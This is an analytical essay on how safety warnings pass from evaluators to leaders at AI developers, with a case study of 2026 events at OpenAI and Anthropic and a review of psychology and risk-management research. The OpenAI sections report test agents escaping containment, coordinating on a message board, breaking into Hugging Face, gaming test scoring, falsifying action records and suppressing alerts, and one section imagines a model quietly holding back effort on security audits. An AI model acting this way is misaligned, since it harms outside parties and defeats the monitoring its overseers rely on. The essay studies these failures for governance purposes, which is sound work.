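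Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, in which the company based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and on how fast its work was advancing, not on anything its existing models had done. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important conclusion.

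### Grades for governance

Independent assessors try to compare such arrangements across companies. NVIDIA's low grade and the Future of Life Institute's criticisms both concerned published policies that were vague about who is told of a risk or who decides. Anthropic's policy names the officers who decide, the criticism they must receive and when the board sees it, so assessors can credit it with much more.

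These grades help identify companies that have no published route for a warning, but they are much less useful for predicting what happens to a warning. Anthropic made the Mythos Preview decision outside its framework, so even a perfect score for the framework would not explain that decision. A grade based on published roles also can't show whether the chief executive read the critics' objections to the Opus 4 report or only the summary.

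On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a broader restriction, a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The longer the pause lasts, the harder it is to dismiss as advertising, because the company loses sales, although it can still use new models internally. Amodei also wrote that outside evaluators with employee-level access had begun work at the company. If they are free to publish what they see, they could report who makes the next such decision and what that person was told.

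## OpenAI in 2026: a disputed rule, a break-in by agents and delayed releases

Anthropic's two restrictions followed planned tests of its models. OpenAI also has a formal route for test results, but its most important warning of 2026 came from what its models did while staff were testing them. After a team first noticed the behaviour, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to realise that its models had broken into another company's systems.

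### How a result reaches OpenAI's leaders

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Staff describe the model's abilities in one report and its safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both before advising the company's leaders, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework. The group is internal, unlike the earlier Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

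Zico Kolter chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the leaders' decisions. The OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano, who worked on AI standards for the US government. His appointment partly addresses Rosie Campbell's worry that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked safety experience.

The two reports are meant to guide deployment decisions, so a research model that nobody plans to release may never go through the full process unless someone suspects that it is Critical.

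### One rule, two readings

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but it activated the safeguards, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

The framework also describes safeguards in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The allegation mattered legally because California prohibits AI developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

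OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card. It interpreted the rule as requiring the extra safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had.

An engineer and a lawyer at the same developer could disagree in the same way as the watchdog and the company. The engineer would probably want the safeguard for any model that is skilled at hacking and deceives its developers, because such a model is dangerous even if it can't work alone for long. The lawyer would check whether the model meets both of the rule's conditions for requiring the safeguard. If the lawyer then reports that the rule doesn't require it, an executive may conclude that the model doesn't need it.

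OpenAI chose the cautious answer when it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold, but when the wording of the rule was unclear, it chose the reading that let it release the model without the extra safeguards. It published that reading alongside the model. The reading may have been what OpenAI meant all along, but outsiders would have more reason to believe this if the company had settled the question before it had a model waiting for release.

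### The warnings before the break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own using software tools. Hundreds of these agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

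The company's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that staff had noticed parts of the problem well before the break-in.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None described |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
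| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to an investigation, and evidence from both companies matched | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |

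The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI reported that when the service failed a week later, the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". These leaders closed the security holes they knew about, a sensible response to a compromised service. The agents found another way onto the internet on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and set up a new message board.

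The leaders might have responded differently if they had also been told that agents in separate tests were helping each other get out. That would have been a reason to keep the tests off, even after the repair, until somebody understood the agents' behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into its categories for safety and security incidents. A security specialist would see an intrusion to clean up, while a researcher who studies how models pursue goals might see a much bigger problem. Engineers at GM made a similar mistake when they treated the faulty ignition switch as an inconvenience.

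Even a modest chance that the agents were getting out would have justified pausing the test, because a pause would have disappointed no customers and delayed little besides research. The on-call staff had a reasonable excuse for letting the test continue, since a hacking test is supposed to produce attacks and an alert during one can look like a sign that it is working.

OpenAI's phrase about which leaders did not know is also too narrow to show whether research managers, the Safety Advisory Group or senior executives had heard about the May observation or the June alert. The report does not identify the on-call staff, anyone they consulted, or whoever approved the restart on 7 July.

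Information moved quickly once OpenAI understood what had happened. Fortune (2026) called it a "stunning turn of events" that a company checking on its own data was the source of the attack. Teams across OpenAI reported regularly to executives, who now knew of a victim, a public announcement and a likely lawsuit. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage.

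It also brought in outside lawyers and hired experts, such as the security firm CrowdStrike, to help them. Companies often do this after a break-in, partly because it may let them claim attorney-client privilege over the experts' work. Outsiders may therefore never see the fullest account of who knew what in June.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

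The company says the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is useful, but on-call staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The more important change is that staff no longer need to show that the agents are dangerous before pausing a test. Similarly, doubt about Opus 4 was enough for Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards.

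OpenAI also promised to define which behaviour staff must report to their superiors and who may pause a test, notify other companies or approve a restart. Those promises suggest some of these responsibilities were unclear in July, though the technical report doesn't state this directly.

Experts raised the February dispute again after the break-in, according to Fortune (2026). They asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against models that deceive their developers, which apply to "large-scale internal deployment". Only a few staff used the research model, and a lawyer might argue that a test is not a deployment, but an engineer might point out that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The argument that had excused GPT-5.3-Codex would be hard to repeat, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent.

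### What outsiders could establish

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored than in stealing answers.

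The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators wrote that no removal had affected their conclusions except where they noted it. They had agreed to answer seven questions about the models and the test. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. As a result, outsiders can read messages that particular agents sent each other on the evening of 8 July, but not what the on-call staff wrote to their managers on 27 June.

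California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

OpenAI's own timeline gives the second claim some support, because staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks earlier. It is weaker evidence for the first, because a company can have a warning in its files without its executives knowing about it, and the published record does not show what OpenAI's executives knew before 20 July. The state subpoenaed OpenAI in September, so its investigators may have better evidence than the public does.

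The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). How serious this is depends on what counts as losing control, since the total might count an agent that opened one forbidden web page the same as an agent that attacked another company.

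Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. The first point has some merit, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had also said their models hacked real systems during testing. But other companies' incidents don't explain why OpenAI disclosed so few of its own.

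### Astra, delayed and cancelled

OpenAI was preparing its next major model, Astra, when the break-in happened. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra's release while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

The two problems made each other worse because the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even before release, and OpenAI had just learned that its test environment could not reliably contain its models. One of the models that gained administrator access inside OpenAI on 19 July was from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI stressed that it had trained the two models differently in the final stages. It is therefore hard to say whether the test results or the break-in did more to delay the launch.

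OpenAI eventually released GPT-6 Astra, but in September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1, because the model had become less honest about its actions and less likely to ask permission. Some news reports in early October, including Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), described this as a delay. A company can later release a delayed model unchanged, but OpenAI had said it would not release GPT-6.1. By mid-November, the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI rated about level with Anthropic's best model.

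The second decision relied on a comparison showing that GPT-6.1 lied more than the previous model. The framework's capability thresholds cover dangerous abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons, not honesty, so none of them could have stopped the model. But the comparison was especially useful because an executive needs little technical knowledge to understand it. OpenAI's testers had no such evidence in April 2025, when they could say only that GPT-4o felt "slightly off".

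If OpenAI followed its framework, Altman or someone he had designated made both decisions after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Axios named no individual in its report on the August delay. Knowing what the group recommended would help show whether the safeguard was its advice to wait or a leader's willingness to overrule its advice to launch.

### The person who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After three and a half years, he resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He wanted the rigour that people expect of a nuclear power plant.

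Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote in his essay that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable (quoted from a TechCrunch report in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

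There is a good case for learning from how people use a released model. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and users noticed it within days. This approach works when a company can spot a failure quickly and undo it, but it works badly when the first failure harms outsiders who never agreed to take part, as happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage there, so slower launches alone would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI would also have had to apply Robinson's standard of care to its experiments.

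The events of early July fit Robinson's description of a company in a hurry. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service on 5 July and restarted its hacking tests two days later. Its decision to cancel GPT-6.1 counts against that description. Robinson's essay is one person's judgement, though he was unusually well placed to see what staff knew before each launch and what they told the public.

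Robinson left soon after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection between the events. A company that tests hacking models has good reason to protect its secrets, but colleagues who don't know what the three did may become more cautious about sharing bad news, even internally.

The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reported in August that other groups had taken over the duties of OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team. OpenAI disputes that the team was closed. An evaluator who had a warning to raise that autumn may have had to work out again whom to tell.

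### When a model does the safety work

AI models now do part of the research their developers use to judge whether the models are safe. If a model does that work badly, the evidence is weaker before any manager or lawyer sees it.

After the break-in, OpenAI used its own models to search critical parts of its infrastructure for security flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model doing such a search could find 40 flaws but reports only 25 because it holds back effort without telling anyone. An executive who read an accurate summary of its report wouldn't learn about the other 15.

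An open refusal would do less damage, because staff would know they needed another way to search. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions might not help, since the model would only have worked badly.

The next group of agents might escape through one of the 15 missing flaws. Earlier drafts of the report would not reveal the omission because they would never have included the flaw, just as no draft of Meta's headset survey could contain answers to questions the company had removed. Staff might notice only if they had planted some flaws beforehand and counted how many the model reported.

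The outside investigation of the break-in also depended on a model. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings and sometimes adopted the agents' point of view. The investigators caught some errors, expected that they had missed others and could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

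In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different action from the one they took, though every case the investigators found was a small trial. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate such records had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the investigators were reading records other than those logs.

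According to the California complaint that Boone describes, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta also cites research the company published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. When an on-call engineer misjudges an alert, as apparently happened on 27 June, somebody can later find the alert and ask why the test continued. If an agent suppresses the alert, the engineer never sees it, and an investigator may not know there was anything to look for.

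## Practices meant to keep a warning intact, and the evidence for them

AI agents that switch off their own monitoring are a new problem. In most of the other cases, people lost or weakened the warning, and organisations have been trying to prevent that for decades. Psychologists have tested some of the remedies in experiments, but the evidence for others consists of interviews, accident reports and advice from their advocates.

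### Fewer steps, and the original document

The most obvious remedy is to put fewer people between the evaluator and the decision-maker. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied what happens when information passes through many people. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading articles about triclosan, a germ-killing chemical with suspected side effects, and then discussed it with a second person. The second discussed it with a third, and so on through about ten people. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information.

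In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 facts and the second repeated 13 of them. The last person mentioned only three, all distorted. People along the chain added seven new claims, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as breast-feeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

Alarming statements survived retelling better than reassuring ones. The researchers' fitted curves imply that by the tenth person, about 24 percent of the alarming statements and 11 percent of the reassuring ones remained, so a message that began with equal numbers of each would end up with about twice as many alarming statements as reassuring ones.

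Moussaïd and colleagues explain this as a loop. Listeners moved about 45 percent of the way from their own opinion towards the tone of the message they heard. They then slanted the message towards their new opinion when they passed it on, though this second tendency was fairly weak. Most participants were already worried about chemicals, so the message became more alarming. In computer simulations, the message drifted towards the group's existing beliefs, even if the original contradicted them.

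A chain of managers who expect their product to be safe would therefore probably soften a warning, as happened at Thiokol. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports other experiments, in which people in a network sent each other signals of danger or safety. When a simulated disaster was coming, false signals of safety at first spread further than true warnings, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. AI developers have little experience of disasters involving their own models, so they may be more like the groups in the first round.

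Each handover a company removes should save some of the facts. In the triclosan chains, losses were heaviest in the first two steps. After that, a fact had roughly a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each step. At that rate, 64 percent of the facts would survive two handovers, but only 33 percent would survive five. But a chief executive can't read every evaluator's report, and a manager who shortens a report may also catch its mistakes.

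A company can attach the evaluator's original warning to the manager's summary. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested something similar with 14 chains of people who wrote to each other about nuclear power or food additives. Each chain split at the sixth position, where one person received only the latest message and another also received the four balanced articles that had started the chain. The people who saw the articles distorted 20 percent of the statements they passed on, compared with 61 percent for the others.

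However, seeing the articles did not make their messages significantly less negative. With only seven chains on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but it suggests that an original document corrects the facts more reliably than it corrects the overall impression. A chief executive who sees a row of green cells before reading the evaluator's four pages may treat those pages as minor qualifications. Reading the evaluator's pages first might help, though Jagiello and Hills did not test the order.

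The evaluator could also approve the one-line summary before it goes to the committee. In the invented hacking case, this would have taken a few minutes, and the evaluator would have noticed that the ten reruns were missing. This approval step would not help if the evaluator felt unable to refuse a manager's wording.

### Numbers beside words

The evaluator in that case wrote that the model was "probably" over the threshold. The reruns supported a probability of roughly 80 percent, but a reader could not tell whether "probably" meant 55 percent or 95.

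Climate scientists have the same difficulty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its probability terms official meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, while others also saw a range of numbers beside each term.

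| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate from words alone | Median estimate with numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

On average, readers who saw only the words did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". The table probably exaggerates this confusion, because half of the sentences with those terms contained a double negative, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. But readers also misread the simpler terms, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent.

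Adding numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 percent. A separate table of definitions helped much less. When volunteers could open one with a click, 13.5 percent of the ranges they gave matched the official ones, compared with 6 percent for volunteers with no guidance. A safety framework that defines its terms in an appendix may have the same weakness.

Later work supports the main result. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes a study of 10,000 people in 24 countries. Seeing numbers raised the share who read the terms as intended from 27 to 40 percent. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people an imaginary intelligence forecast about the survival of civilians in a crisis. Numbers alone worked as well as numbers with words, and both worked better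 than words alone. An evaluator can therefore leave out "likely" and write the percentage.

Evaluators may not want to give probabilities as numbers. Mandel and Irwin cite several earlier studies in which people preferred to send words but receive numbers. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, point out that vague terms can help the sender save face and subtly influence the reader's decision. "There is a chance the model is over the threshold" and "it is doubtful that the model is over the threshold" could both describe a 30 percent probability, but they encourage opposite decisions.

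Intelligence agencies have long resisted putting numbers on their estimates because they fear that a precise figure will make a guess look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather additional information. If executives at AI companies react the same way, an evaluator who writes "80 percent" has a better chance of getting two more weeks to rerun tests than one who writes "probably".

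The same researchers found that when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were already poor at estimating. Friedman and colleagues think training might correct this. A developer could help by recording its evaluators' estimates and comparing them with later results. The reruns would have shown within two weeks whether the estimate of 80 percent was reasonable, although it takes many such estimates to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

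A number also fails to convey a warning clearly if readers disagree about what it describes. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define the event as precisely as they can. "An 80 percent chance that the true score is above 25 percent" is very different from "an 80 percent chance that the model is dangerous", and an executive who hears only "80 percent" may assume either.

### Facts that only one person holds

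Even if a warning reaches the right committee, the members may not discuss it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups to choose between imaginary political candidates. In a simplified version by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, three people all know the same three good points about candidate B. Candidate A has four good points, but each person knows only two of them, one that everyone knows and one that no one else does. Each person therefore starts out preferring B, although together they have the evidence that A is better.

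When every member had all the information, the groups chose the better candidate 83 percent of the time. When the information was divided among the members, they mostly discussed what everyone already knew, the discussion supported what they already preferred, and the groups tended to choose the worse candidate.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a safety committee has eight members, and each has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all eight know will come up unless all eight leave it out, so its chance of being mentioned is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 percent. A fact that only one member knows has a 30 percent chance. The time limit in the hacking test could therefore go unmentioned even if every member were careful and honest.

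How a committee understands its task may also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave groups of university students a murder mystery with scattered clues. Groups were better at finding the culprit if they believed the clues were sufficient to solve the case than if they thought they could only make a judgement. A safety committee might therefore do better to ask "Is the true score above 25 percent?" than "Are we comfortable with this launch?" But some questions about AI have no definite answer, and a committee that pretends otherwise may become too confident.

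A chair can reduce the problem by collecting each member's estimate and most important reason in writing before anyone speaks, then starting the discussion with the facts that only one member wrote down. A company can also appoint someone to argue against the launch. This works less well if everyone knows the critic is playing a role, because the others can listen politely and still vote as they had planned.

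These methods assume that people are willing to share what they know. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found in 1970 that people were less willing to pass on bad news than good news, even when they had not caused it. They called this the "mum effect". In software projects, the person with the bad news often has something to lose. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers and reported in 2007 that the managers biased their status reports about 60 percent of the time and were twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse.

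Those figures are only a rough guide because they depend on what managers were willing to admit, but they suggest that an executive should not take a row of green cells at face value. Asking for objections at the end of a meeting isn't much of a check either, since Thiokol's engineers stayed silent when Reinartz did so. Written estimates would have made silence harder, because each engineer would have had to write a false answer to agree.

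### How far the experiments apply to companies

The participants in the triclosan study were strangers paid a flat 15 euros to chat. They had no notes and no duty to be accurate, and nobody would suffer if they forgot something. Evaluators write reports, know the subject and can answer follow-up questions, so they probably lose fewer facts at each step. Jagiello and Hills found that people who knew more about a topic passed on less of the slant they received. The study's loss rates are therefore a poor forecast of what happens inside a developer, though people there still seem likely to bend a message towards their own opinions.

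In some ways, a warning is harder to keep intact in a company than in the experiment. No participant worried about a promotion or had spent a year building the product under discussion. Launch pressure might also matter, but its effect is hard to predict. A follow-up with the same articles, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, suggests that stress made people exaggerate the danger less, which could reduce panic or weaken a true warning.

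The findings on numbers probably apply best, because the way people read a sentence changes less between a laboratory and an office than the way they behave towards a boss. Friedman and colleagues also tested both ordinary volunteers and professionals in a related field, and found no support for common objections to numbers in either group. The experiments on scattered facts are harder to apply, because members of a real committee usually know who is responsible for what and can ask, and they may also know that the chair has already decided.

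A developer could check with little effort whether warnings reach its chief executive intact. Before a launch decision, the evaluator and the chief executive would each write down the probability that the model is over the threshold, without seeing the other's answer. If the evaluator wrote 80 percent and the chief executive wrote 10, the company would know before the launch, in time to act, that the warning had not got through. After 20 launches, it would also know how often this happens. The comparison would not show which of them was right, and an executive who expected a lawsuit might refuse to write anything down.

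### People who speak both languages

Someone with interactional expertise can ask about the gap between two such numbers. Most studies of such people at work are small. In 2022 Nadia Nahar and colleagues published interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations who built products containing machine learning. Data scientists and software engineers, who have more in common than an evaluator and a lawyer do, often misunderstood each other's needs. The researchers recommended clearer documentation and more direct contact between the teams.

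Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed employees responsible for AI ethics at technology companies in 2023. The employees found it hard to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and they struggled to express their concerns in the metrics their companies used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues they relied on. Someone who explains evaluators' concerns to executives needs years of conversation to learn to do it well, and a company can undo that work by changing its teams every few months.

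For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts who help organisations adopt AI systems. They reported that people developed more realistic expectations after using a system and seeing it fail, especially when knowledgeable colleagues supported them. An executive at a developer might likewise learn from watching a few of the hacking attempts that ran out of time. However, the experts worked on adopting AI, not on deciding whether a new model was too dangerous to release, and a vivid but unusual demonstration can mislead an executive.

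Two French public research institutes, INSERM for health and INRA for agriculture, employ panel managers to do this kind of interpreting. When a government body asks for advice on a subject such as stress at work or pain in animals, the managers recruit scientists from several disciplines. The managers don't do research on the subject, but they learn enough to question those who do. Each scientist presents their field's findings to the others, and the managers ask the scientists why they left out particular papers. The managers also try to recruit members of rival schools of thought, because a panel from one school may never notice what it has ignored.

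The managers then write the summary and give it to the panel to correct. Scientists who would hesitate to criticise an eminent colleague are happy to criticise a manager, which brings out disagreements that had stayed hidden in the meetings. An AI developer could copy this by having a fairly junior employee draft the executive summary and asking every evaluator to criticise it. The evidence that this works comes mainly from the managers and panel members themselves, and nobody has compared their panels with similar ones without such managers. Panels also have months to settle a disagreement, while an evaluator may have a week.

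### Safety cases and paperwork

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for the claim, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports it. For the invented hacking test, a very short one might read:

- Claim: the model can't reliably break into company networks.
- Argument: a model with that ability would succeed in at least 25 percent of the test attempts.
- Evidence: the model succeeded in 18 percent of them.

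The evidence is accurate, but the time limit undermines the argument, because a capable model could also score 18 percent if it ran out of time. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The people writing the safety case must record it and then either answer it or change the claim. Removing the time limit from the safety case would therefore mean deleting a formally raised objection, whereas it could drop out of the manager's one-line summary without anyone noticing.

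Barrett and colleagues worked through a real template for this kind of argument. Its main claim was that releasing a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two supporting claims were that the system would not make ordinary attackers more effective and that it could not carry out new kinds of attack. The researchers recommend that people outside the team, including some from outside the company, look for defeaters. Staff should then deal first with those that could most damage the argument, considering how likely each is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve.

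The paper also distinguishes the risk a case describes from the confidence the case deserves. If a weather forecaster's predictions of sunny days are wrong one time in 20, listeners can have 95 percent confidence in them. A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. It would struggle to support "the model poses no cyber risk", but it may have good evidence that "the chance of an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage is below 1 percent a year". An executive needs to see both the claim and the confidence, since high confidence in a weak claim may still leave a lot of risk.

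Barrett and colleagues recommend using pictures rather than text, where possible, for executives with little technical background. The evidence for this is mixed. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) compared ordinary probability terms with lines or shapes that became thicker or darker as the probability changed. Analysts noticed differences in probability better from words than from thickness, and about equally well from words and darkness. Diagrams may still be good at showing which part of an argument is weakest, but a percentage seems safer for a single probability.

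Barrett and colleagues also proposed using language models instead of a panel of human experts to estimate how likely each defeater is. Others can repeat this procedure more easily than one that relies on people. But if a developer's own models might hold back effort on safety work, it would be unwise to rely on their estimates without checking some against human judgement.

Safety cases have failed badly in other industries. In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had recently prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that careful work would have exposed the danger. The company had left about 40 percent of the hazards open without telling its customer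 how many remained open. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case became a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe after the type had flown for over 30 years.

He suggested calling such documents "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of collecting support for a conclusion they had already reached. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand. An AI developer with a launch date has the same temptation to write the conclusion first. A long safety case may even be worse than a slide, because its length suggests that someone has checked everything. A committee can test whether the conclusion came first by asking the writers what evidence would have led them to advise against release. If the writers can't think of any, they probably weren't looking for it.

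### A risk officer with a line to the board

Someone has to keep track of the open doubts after the meeting ends. Banks and insurers often give this job to a chief risk officer, a senior executive who oversees the company's risks but does not run the businesses that create them. The officer usually leads a central risk team that collects and compares reports from every department. At GM, a central team with access to both the lawyers' claims and the engineers' complaints might have noticed the pattern in the ignition switch failures years earlier.

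The officer may also have the right to speak to directors without the chief executive's permission or presence. Ideally, the chief executive also can't dismiss the officer acting alone. These protections are meant to help when the directors have doubts about the chief executive, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of work for AI developers. Each major risk has a named owner who must manage it. The board oversees senior managers' decisions, and independent auditors, protected from colleagues' pressure, can challenge those decisions. Under the framework, developers would also decide before the final training run which test results will require which safeguards. That would leave less to argue about in the week before a launch and give the risk officer a written commitment to point to.

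The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains much of this. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to assign four responsibilities for severe risks:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A committee of the board |
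| Managing each risk day to day | Senior executives and the heads of the relevant teams |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | A chief risk officer or similar executive |
| Checking independently that it works | Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate |

The executive in the third row must not also be in charge of research or product development. The company must also give all these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. At Cruise, a named owner would have known it was their job to tell the regulators about the dragging. But the code lets each company decide how to divide the work, and a chart of responsibilities does not show whether a risk officer has ever stopped anything.

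The best evidence for having risk officers report directly to the board comes from banking. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. The reporting line may not have caused the difference, because careful boards may be more likely both to want such reports and to avoid bad loans. A bank's risk officer can also draw on long records of bad loans, whereas an AI developer's would have to argue from uncertain tests about events that have never happened. A board of non-specialists might then find the chief executive more persuasive.

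If every evaluator has to send findings through a central risk team, a busy or timid risk officer can fail to pass any of them on. It is safer to keep the evaluators' normal reporting route open and send the risk officer a copy of each important report.

### Protected channels

When the normal route fails, an employee may need another way to report a danger without putting their job at risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate.

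Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel through which these employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

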